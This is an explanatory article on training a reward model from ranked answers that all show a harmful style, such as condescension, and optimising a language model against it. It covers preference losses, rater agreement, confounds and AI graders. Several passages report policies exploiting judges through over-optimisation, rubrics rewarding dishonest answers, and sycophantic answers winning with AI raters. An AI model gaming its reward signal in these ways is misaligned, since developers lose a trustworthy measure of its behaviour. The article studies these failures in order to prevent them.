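# Training a judge on ranked bad answers and optimising a language model against it to remove a harmful style

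## What the method does and why anyone would use it

A language model answers a prompt, which is a piece of text, by drawing one word or word fragment after another from a probability distribution. Developers can change that distribution by training the model further, and much of this later training concerns style, such as how long answers are, how warm they sound, and whether they lecture. Some styles do harm regardless of the content. For example, an assistant might explain a tax form correctly while sneering at the person who asked, or flatter someone into a bad decision. The *unwanted style* is whichever harmful style a developer is trying to remove.

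To remove a harmful style from a language model, developers can collect answers that show the style to different degrees and have people rank them. They then train a second model to predict the ranking, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This is a special case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of chat assistants have used widely since 2022. Unusually, none of the ranked answers needs to be free of the style, so developers rely on the second model to score a clean answer above anything it saw in training.

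### From four bad answers to a trained model

Suppose an assistant talks down to its users. A developer asks it how to read a payslip and samples four answers. All four contain condescending remarks: the first has 5 in 250 words, the second 4 in 200, the third 3 in 150 and the fourth 2 in 100.

The model that produced these four answers is the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole answer. Sampling the four answers is the first step of the chain.

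Next, a person ranks the answers, from the one with 2 remarks down to the one with 5. A ranking of four answers contains six *preference pairs*. Each pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label that marks the better one.

The developer then trains the *judge* (called a reward model or preference model in papers), a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for freedom from the unwanted style. It usually starts as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the judge until the better answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. Real datasets cover many prompts. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained their judge on rankings for 33,000 prompts.

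The last step is *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy answers new prompts, the judge scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This step needs no labellers because the judge replaces them. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, called the *reference model*, and penalise the policy for moving far from it.

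On the payslip prompt, the policy at first gives more answers like the fourth. It may eventually produce an answer with one remark or none, and the judge then has to *extrapolate*, which means scoring an answer outside the range that the labeller ranked.

### Why a ranking helps when no answer is good

A policy trained to imitate only the best answer would, if the imitation succeeded, still make about 2 condescending remarks per answer. Imitating all four would give an average of 3.5. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Imitation training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people wrote, so the model spreads its probability over all the examples, including poor ones. The objective also doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it treats an eight-word sneering aside in a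 hundred-word answer as eight more words to reproduce.

Ranking the answers adds information about which changes improve them. Each reduction in the number of remarks, from 5 to 4, 3 and 2, made the answer better. A judge that has learned this pattern will score an answer with 0 remarks higher still, even though its training data contained no such answer. Lambert also notes that imitation training adjusts the model word by word toward particular examples, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

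People can also rank things that they could not make. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, given by choosing between short clips. Style is a milder case, because many people can write one respectful answer about payslips, but fewer can write ten thousand answers, on subjects from tax to chemotherapy, without ever talking down to the reader. A labeller who could not answer a question about chemotherapy can often still tell which of two answers is more patronising.

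There is decent evidence that training on comparisons can make a model produce better outputs than the human examples it started from. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a model trained on comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned by imitation. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length differences explained about a third of their lead over imitation. After correcting for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

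This differs slightly from training a judge only on bad answers, because the ranked summaries included the human references, which were fairly good. Experiments with ranked poor demonstrations in simulated robotics and video games are a closer match.

Length causes trouble in the payslip example too. All four answers contain exactly one condescending remark for every 50 words. A judge that counts remarks and a judge that merely counts words therefore fit the ranking equally well, and they part company only on new answers:

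| Answer | Remarks | Words | Score if the judge counts remarks | Score if the judge counts words (per 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 250 | −5 | −5 |
| Second | 4 | 200 | −4 | −4 |
| Third | 3 | 150 | −3 | −3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 100 | −2 | −2 |
| New, clean and thorough | 0 | 300 | 0 | −6 |
| New, curt and rude | 3 | 50 | −3 | −1 |

The word-counting judge would steer the policy toward short but still sneering answers. Length in this case is a *confound*, a feature that varies with the unwanted style in the data and that the judge may learn instead of that style.

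### Prompting, filtering and clean examples

This method takes a lot of work to change a tone of voice, and there are simpler remedies. The simplest is to put an instruction in the system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and that users do not normally see. Lambert mentions patching behaviour as one of the ordinary uses of system prompts. If an instruction not to talk down to people works in every kind of conversation, nobody needs a judge, but it may work only partly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models, when prompted to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model they had started from, so training helped beyond the instruction alone. But GPT-3 was far worse at following instructions than current models are, so the gap could well be smaller today.

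A filter blocks bad answers without changing the policy. Some of the earlier chatbot research that Ouyang and colleagues review did this by blocking particular words. A word list can't identify condescension, because words like "simply" and "obviously" are harmless most of the time, so the filter would need something like a judge anyway. It also needs an acceptable answer to let through. On the payslip prompt, a strict filter rejects all four answers, and a lenient one that keeps the best still delivers an answer with two condescending remarks.

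Developers can instead remove offending documents before the model trains on them. Ouyang and colleagues cite one such attempt, in which the model produced less harmful text but became slightly worse at language modelling. They also warn that efforts to reduce toxicity can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

Fine-tuning on clean answers is the strongest alternative. It is simpler, it has no judge that can go wrong, and Lambert calls RLHF far more costly. Clean answers have also become easier to obtain. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises its own answer against a written principle, revises it, and is then trained on the revision. A developer could edit the condescension out of the payslip answers in the same way. But the revising model has to detect the style first, and it may not detect a habit as ingrained as flattery.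 On Lambert's reading of the literature, fine-tuning on clean answers also tends to generalise less well to new domains than RLHF does, which matters for a style that can appear in answers on any topic.

Developers often use both demonstrations and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained it further with ranking and reinforcement learning.

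### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Researchers had trained agents on human scores and rankings for years before anyone applied the idea to language models. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks. In their system, the policy acted while a person compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the judge trained on the comparisons collected so far. The tasks were playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots, and most needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

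Stiennon and colleagues applied the chain to summaries and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared preference modelling with imitation, using an all-purpose assistant as its test case. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published their work a few months later. They had hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs, and the contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small differences in how it collected the data. In 2023 another team introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate judge.

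### Judges, rubrics and AI graders in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train judges, but increasingly use them alongside other graders. The older kind of judge returns only a number, as in the chain above. The newer kind, a *generative reward model*, is a language model that typically writes out its reasoning about an answer before giving a verdict.

For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, some of which used bad answers deliberately drawn from a stronger model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they trained a generative judge instead, arguing that such judges generalise better and are harder for the policy to exploit. The judge's training data still included human preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative judge compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt.

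In the tests of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), judges that output only a score did better than the newer generative judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the generative judges improved much more with size. A team that wants a small, cheap judge for one style may be better off with the older, score-only design.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved furthest from this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks without a checkable answer, the company replaced number-only judges with a generative judge and training data guided by *rubrics*. These are written lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. The policy itself does the grading and is also trained to grade, and DeepSeek reports that a minimal set of human annotations was enough.

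Other developers use more than one kind of grader. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun used a trained pairwise judge on open-ended tasks and a rubric-based AI grader on research reports. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of trained judge, and uses answers written by human experts as reference points for style.

A rubric for the payslip prompt might contain the line "makes no remark implying that the reader is slow". Anyone can inspect such a line, and it sets an explicit target of zero, which the ranking of four bad answers does not. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) goes further and argues that judges that give only a number fail for theoretical reasons. It cites a proof about *over-optimisation*, which is training past the point where answers get worse as the judge's score rises. According to the proof, this starts among the highest-scoring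 answers, where such judges cannot reliably tell excellent answers from good ones. That is a difficulty for a judge trained only on bad answers, because the clean answers it is supposed to find are all better than any in its training data.

The survey also claims that rubrics resist exploitation through their structure alone, which looks too strong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) treats a rubric as another proxy that a policy can exploit, and tests whether AI-written rubrics reward dishonest answers over an honest admission that the evidence does not settle the question. The gains it cites for rubric training, up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a science one, also concern content more than style. Rubrics seem better for a style that someone can describe, while rankings remain useful when people recognise a style but cannot describe it.

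AI graders now do much of the labelling as well, mostly because they are cheaper. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. He also thinks most teams don't need to train their own judge, because the leading models already get extensive training in judging.

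That advice may not hold for matters of taste. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf model matched the reference preferences between stories 60.0% of the time, while a judge trained for the task matched them 83.2% of the time. A general-purpose grader can probably be trusted more with condescension than with story-writing, but less than with arithmetic.

A reward for style recently went wrong at OpenAI. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward signal that turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company removed the signal and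 filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested that model noticed the goblins at once.

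## Collecting and ranking the answers

Two people who rank answers to payslip questions by condescension may understand the word differently. One may read "as you can see at the top of the page" as a direction and the other as a sneer. A judge trained on both people's rankings learns a mix of the two interpretations, so the rankers need a shared definition of condescension before they start.

### Defining the style so that raters agree

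Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much a definition helps. They split 60 people into three groups and had each group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Researchers usually report this sort of agreement as *kappa* (κ), which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

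A κ of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The group that went by personal feeling agreed 74% of the time, but its κ was only 0.20 because most labels fell on one side and chance would have produced about 67% agreement. A group with a short definition of hate speech did no better, with a κ of 0.15. The group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

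A one-line definition of condescension is therefore probably of little use. Useful guidelines for the payslip prompt would list what counts, such as implying that the reader should already know something, and what doesn't, such as explaining a basic term that the reader asked about. They would also include borderline examples. Most people need to revise such guidelines. For *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), annotators refined their instructions over rounds of discussion, and three experts then reached a κ above 0.70. But they were labelling whether an answer sided with the user, which is probably easier to define than tone.

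Raters tend to agree more when the guidelines describe something visible in the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The experts' median weighted κ, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.69 on whether the supporter asked questions that drew the other person out. It was 0.49 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, the item closest to condescension. Paid online crowdworkers had more trouble with dismissal. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead.

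A developer can split a vague style into parts that raters check separately. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift in the answer toward that cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy or of another standard of good reasoning. In a pilot with 48 interactions, pairs of raters gave the same final verdict 86% of the time, although two of the three raters had also helped write the paper. Recording the guideline behind each label also helps. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), ordinary annotation doesn't preserve this link, so nobody can tell whether a strange label came from a careless rater or a bad rule.

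It seems sensible to have some ordinary users help experts write the guidelines that define condescension, because its harm depends on how a reply comes across to the reader. In the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, some of the support-seekers had rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine questions they answered, crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did, with a median κ of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this may only be because support-seekers and crowdworkers both rated generously.

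### Choosing prompts and answers

Prompts have to cover situations where the style could appear. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied flattery using 100 generated questions in which the user voices an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. To study condescension, the questions would instead reveal the user's inexperience, in subjects as varied as payslips, cooking, code and chemotherapy. If all the prompts concern tax, the judge may not learn to recognise condescension in other subjects.

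The simplest way to get answers is to sample the policy several times per prompt, which also trains the judge on the kind of text it will later score. If the samples are too similar, a developer can ask for more of the style. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic, and human raters scored its flattery 0.69 points above the baseline of 5.41 on a nine-point scale.

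Another option is to have a model revise an answer repeatedly and keep every version. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) did this for harmful answers, with four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt. A judge's harmlessness scores rose with each round, so the versions were already in ranked order. But helpfulness scores fell, and a judge trained on these versions could learn to reward unhelpfulness. The improvements in harmlessness were also uneven, because the first revision almost always removed most of the harm.

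The answers need to vary in how condescending they are, because a preference pair carries information only if its two answers differ. If all four payslip answers each contained three condescending remarks, the rater would have to guess or judge by something else, such as length. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred one answer and discarded the weakest preferences. Large differences are also easier to label. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers agree more at the extremes of a hate scale.

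The dataset should include some close pairs as well as pairs with large differences, because two answers may differ by a single remark near the end of training. Close pairs are mislabelled more often, but some noise is tolerable. T-REX, a method that learns from ranked poor demonstrations in video games and simulated robotics, still worked when part of the ranking was wrong.

Broken answers should be removed before anyone ranks them. For *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators labelled 48 answers as correct or incorrect, 10 of which had been cut off by a length limit. The annotators' agreement (κ) was 0.63 on the complete answers and 0.14 on the truncated ones. Tone is unlikely to be easier to judge than correctness when an answer is truncated.

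### Pairs, rankings and ratings

Raters can compare two answers at a time, rank a whole set, or score each answer. A full ranking produces the most preference pairs per answer read. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A rater who compared the 6 pairs separately would have to read each of the four answers three times.

The six labels from one ranking give less information than six separate judgements, because one mistake can affect several labels. If the rater wrongly puts the worst payslip answer first, three of the six labels are wrong. Separate comparisons can also reveal a rater's confusion. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has probably not understood the guidelines, and a ranking cannot record such a cycle. Pairs are also easier to judge when answers are long, since few people can keep nine long answers in mind.

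Ratings can show whether any of the answers is acceptable, which rankings and pairs cannot. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues, describes red-teaming work in which crowdworkers tried to get a model to say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers then trained a model to predict the rating.

People use rating scales differently, and so do models. On the same conversations with the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann found an average flattery rating of 5.41 from people and 6.29 from an AI rater. A constant gap like this doesn't affect a ranking, because it shifts both answers equally, but it would distort a dataset that mixed the two sets of ratings. A reasonable compromise is to rank the answers and also mark each one as acceptable or not, which would show that even the top answer in the payslip ranking is unacceptable.

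### Keeping other differences out

Real preference data also has confounds, though less extreme ones than length in the payslip example. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several popular judges. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Anyone training a judge can first run the same count on their own data for length, lists, apologies and anything else that might vary with the style.

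The most direct remedy is to make matched pairs, in which a developer rewrites an answer so that only the style changes. For example, the third payslip answer has 3 remarks in 150 words. A model could rewrite it with 1 remark, keeping the explanation and the length the same, so that length can't account for the label.

The difficulty is that rewriting changes other things as well. A model that removes a sneer may also fix a typo or smooth the grammar, and the judge could learn to reward the smoothing. *RATE* (2024) proposes a second rewrite to deal with this. On the payslip answer it would work as follows:

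1. A model rewrites the original to remove two of the three remarks.
2. The model rewrites the result to put two remarks back.
3. The developer discards the original and pairs the two rewrites.

Both remaining answers have been through the rewriter, so its habits should appear in both and mostly cancel. They cancel fully only if the model has the same habits when adding remarks as when removing them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses model-written rewrites, for instance to worsen one quality of an answer while changing little else, and acknowledges that exact matches are unattainable. Making an answer worse may suit this method better than cleaning it, because a policy with an ingrained bad habit can presumably add condescension more reliably than remove it.

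Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to build pairs for five features, including length, jargon and sycophancy. Their results also show that it is hard to make pairs that differ in only one feature. In the example they print, the flattering sentence is much longer than its plain counterpart. Adding rewritten pairs to the training data, with the exaggerated answer marked as worse, reduced the judges' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained. The judges did about as well as before on a general test of judges.

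### How noisy human labels are

Bai and colleagues took almost the opposite approach to the one Röttger and colleagues recommend when training their helpful and harmless assistant. They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. They selected workers by how well they wrote, without testing their labels. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

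The 63% agreement rate implies that roughly one label in four is wrong, if both groups pick the truly better answer with the same probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, which gives p ≈ 0.75.

Training can tolerate random mistakes at this rate. The choices of the largest judge that Bai and colleagues trained matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did, presumably because errors in different directions cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. An outside audit of the dataset also found several systematic errors, which don't cancel out.

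The audit is Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. In the harmless part of the dataset, crowdworkers had baited a model and picked the more harmful of two answers, an instruction that Bai and colleagues later advised against. The other answer then counted as the preferred one. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these preferred answers and sorted them into three groups:

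| Preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: won only because the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

When people rank bad answers, some harmful ones can be expected to come first. Unhelpful answers that come first are a bigger problem because they teach the judge to treat confused answers as free of the harmful style.

 

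There is some evidence that models learn this. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three small, older models on the data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of a GPT-2 model trained on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% for one trained only on the helpful part.

Topic also caused trouble because it can affect which sort of answer tends to win, even though both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, where refusals and confused replies often won. The GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Removing all prompts with identity terms cut its refusals on a general set of safe prompts from 34% to 23%. The same change helped a second model and made no real difference to the third.

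### Letting a model do the ranking

*Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. Bai and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and asked a second model to choose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a written principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options and rescaled them to sum to 1. If the model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, with the rest on other words, the label is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 in favour of A.

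These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because they preserve the model's uncertainty. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, the reasoning had already settled the choice, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme answers. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the judge more robust than using a single principle. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and kept human labels for helpfulness.

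For a style, the appeal is that a developer can change the definition and relabel everything without hiring anyone. Whether the labels are any good depends on how well models recognise the style. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested an AI rater against six people on violations of a written rubric, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested one on whether an answer suggests that the user did something wrong. Their results stand below beside those for flattery and empathy:

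| Source | What the raters judged | AI with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rubric violations | κ 0.71 | κ 0.76 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | Whether the answer faults the user | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Flattery, from 1 to 9 | correlation 0.45 | correlation 0.22 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Empathic communication, median of 21 items | κ 0.60 | κ 0.58 |
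| Kumar and colleagues | Dismissing emotions | κ 0.17 | κ 0.49 |

AI raters agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on most of these measures. Two of the comparisons favour the AI somewhat, because they set it against the majority or median of several people, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed poorly with people about condescension. Newer models may do better, but a good average across measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the style being removed.

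Fine distinctions are also harder than yes-or-no verdicts. In *PersistBench* (2026), an AI rater's sycophancy score matched the human score exactly in 27 of 50 cases and came within one point in 42. A ranking has to order answers correctly even when they differ by only one point. Researchers have nonetheless had some success using AI to rank answers that are all wrong, which is a similar task.

The wording of the question also affects the ranking. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three leading models of early 2025 which of two answers they preferred, without mentioning flattery. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A model may therefore recognise flattery when asked about it but still reward it when asked only which answer is better, so a developer who wants to remove flattery should ask about it explicitly.

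### What people still have to do

Someone has to write the definition that an AI ranker applies, and the ranker will apply a bad one as consistently as a good one. Bai and colleagues admit they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a wider group of people should write such principles in future.

People also need to check a sample of the AI's labels. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a sound design. Two annotators independently applied the AI rater's rubric without knowing which model had written each answer, and the sample covered the full range of the AI's scores. A purely random sample might contain mostly obvious cases and make the ranker look better than it is. For the same reason, a sample of ranked pairs should include many that the AI rated as close.

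The sample can't be tiny. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* cites a calculation that three raters need at least 113 answers to establish a κ of 0.6 with a lower bound of 0.5. With 50 answers, as in PersistBench, an observed match rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 68%.

Disputed cases also need human review. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI raters checked AI tutors' answers and disagreed on 530 of them. The authors reviewed all 530 and found sycophancy in 520, so when only one rater flagged an answer, it was nearly always right. They also reviewed 100 answers on which the raters had agreed, and changed 10 from acceptable to sycophantic. Two models can miss the same problem, and a developer who sends people only the disagreements won't find it.

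## Training the judge on the rankings

A ranking orders a few answers to one prompt, but training the policy requires a score for any answer it might write. Developers usually turn rankings into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula also used to rank sports teams from match results.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The model gives every answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

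P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from a simple model of rater error. Every answer has a true score, and each rater perceives that score plus a personal error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for everyone, this gives the probability above. Normally distributed errors lead to a very similar formula. Both versions assume that raters agree on one true score and differ only by chance, which is doubtful for condescension unless the raters share detailed guidelines.

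A sports league can estimate a separate score for each team because every team plays many matches. Similarly, the 130 models in the chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues use as a reference point took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. But an answer in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison, so the judge has to predict its score from the text. Predicting from the text also lets the judge score answers that nobody has compared.

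Training adjusts the judge to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the judge scores the four payslip answers at minus their number of remarks, so −5, −4, −3 and −2. The six pairs then give these losses:

| Score gap | Number of pairs | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss per pair |
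|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The mean loss over the six pairs is (3 × 0.313 + 2 × 0.127 + 0.049) / 6 = 0.207. An untrained judge that scores all four answers equally has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 on every pair. The word-counting judge also reaches 0.207, so a low loss does not rule out a confound.

Each training step pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 for a pair with equal scores and 0.05 for a pair that the judge already separates by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in focus on hard examples. But the force is greatest, close to 1, for pairs that the judge confidently orders the opposite way to the rater, and the rater mislabelled some of these.

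Raters sometimes also record how strongly they prefer an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 to match. This raised their judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences left accuracy at 91.5%.

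### Learning from whole rankings

The Bradley–Terry loss treats the six payslip pairs as six separate observations, although they come from one ranking. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It imagines a rater who picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If w stands for e^r and the answers are numbered from best to worst, the probability of a ranking of four is:

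P = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) × w₂/(w₂ + w₃ + w₄) × w₃/(w₃ + w₄)

The payslip scores give 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313, so the loss is 1.16. Equal scores would make all 24 orders equally likely, with a loss of 3.18. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses the formula to train a judge that scores several answers at once.

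The two losses respond differently to ranking mistakes. If a rater wrongly puts the payslip answer with 5 remarks first, the Plackett–Luce loss rises by 3.0 and the sum of the six pairwise losses rises by 6.0. If the rater instead puts the answer with 2 remarks last, the rises are 5.5 and 6.0. The Plackett–Luce loss therefore rises much less than the pairwise sum when a bad answer is wrongly ranked first, but almost as much when a good one is wrongly ranked last.

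The listwise form makes most sense when raters ranked whole sets and neighbouring answers in the ranking clearly differ. Neighbours are often hard to separate. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a judge ranked 3,854 sets of five answers. The best and worst answers were usually far apart, but 11.52% of the sets contained an exact tie, partly because the judge's scores were rounded. The researchers kept only sets with no ties and large gaps between neighbours. With pairs, a developer can drop one doubtful comparison and keep the others.

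### Fixing the scale

The scores of −5 to −2 don't minimise the loss for the payslip ranking. Doubling them to −10, −8, −6 and −4 lowers the mean loss from 0.207 to 0.070, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about 0.00002. If every label agrees with the order, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and the judge becomes more certain without learning anything new about condescension. During the later optimisation, wider gaps also make the reward stronger relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

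Developers can stop the stretching with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large values. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this when it converts comparisons between coding attempts into scores. In the payslip example, adding 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores to the mean loss would make about 1.4 the best spacing for evenly spaced scores. Short training has a similar effect. Bai and colleagues typically trained the judges for their helpful and harmless assistant on each comparison only once.

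Noise in the labels also limits the scale of the scores. If raters choose the better of two neighbouring answers 75% of the time, the best score gap for that pair is log 3, or about 1.1. A larger gap would increase the loss on the mistaken labels by more than it reduced the loss on the correct ones. Under Bradley–Terry, answers two places apart should then have a gap of 2.2, so raters should choose the better one 90% of the time, which a developer can check. If they do so only 80% of the time, a single score with a fixed amount of noise doesn't describe their choices well.

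### Where "acceptable" begins

The penalty in the payslip example also centres the scores on zero, making them roughly −2.1, −0.7, 0.7 and 2.1. The answer with 2 condescending remarks now has a positive score only because it ranked above the other three, and it is no more acceptable than before.

Rankings can't correct this, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 95 to 98 fit the payslip ranking as well as −5 to −2. Adding more prompts doesn't help either if raters only compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so payslip answers could score around 95 and chemotherapy answers around −5 without affecting the loss. The scores may not drift that far apart, because a single network scores all the prompts, but the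 labels don't prevent it. The best judge that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on one benchmark, and they warn against interpreting any such score on its own.

The judge has therefore learned which bad answers are less bad, but not how high a score an answer needs to be acceptable. This may not matter much during optimisation, since several reinforcement learning algorithms only compare a policy's answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change the comparison. It does matter when a developer wants to use the score to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

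A clean answer can supply the missing point. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show that under Bradley–Terry the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score is the log-odds of beating that reference:

r(answer) − r(reference) = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose someone edits the condescension out of a payslip answer and the judge scores the result at 0. If the original, with its 2 condescending remarks, scores −2, it has about a 12% chance of beating the clean version. A score of 0 then means that raters like an answer exactly as much as the clean one. This requires the clean answer's score to be right, so some of the training comparisons should include clean answers. Otherwise that score is an extrapolation.

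A developer would also need a clean answer for each prompt, unless raters compare answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts seems to suit condescension, because a rater can judge whether an answer about a payslip is more patronising than one about chemotherapy. Each such comparison constrains the difference between the two prompts' constants, though raters may also react to the topics.

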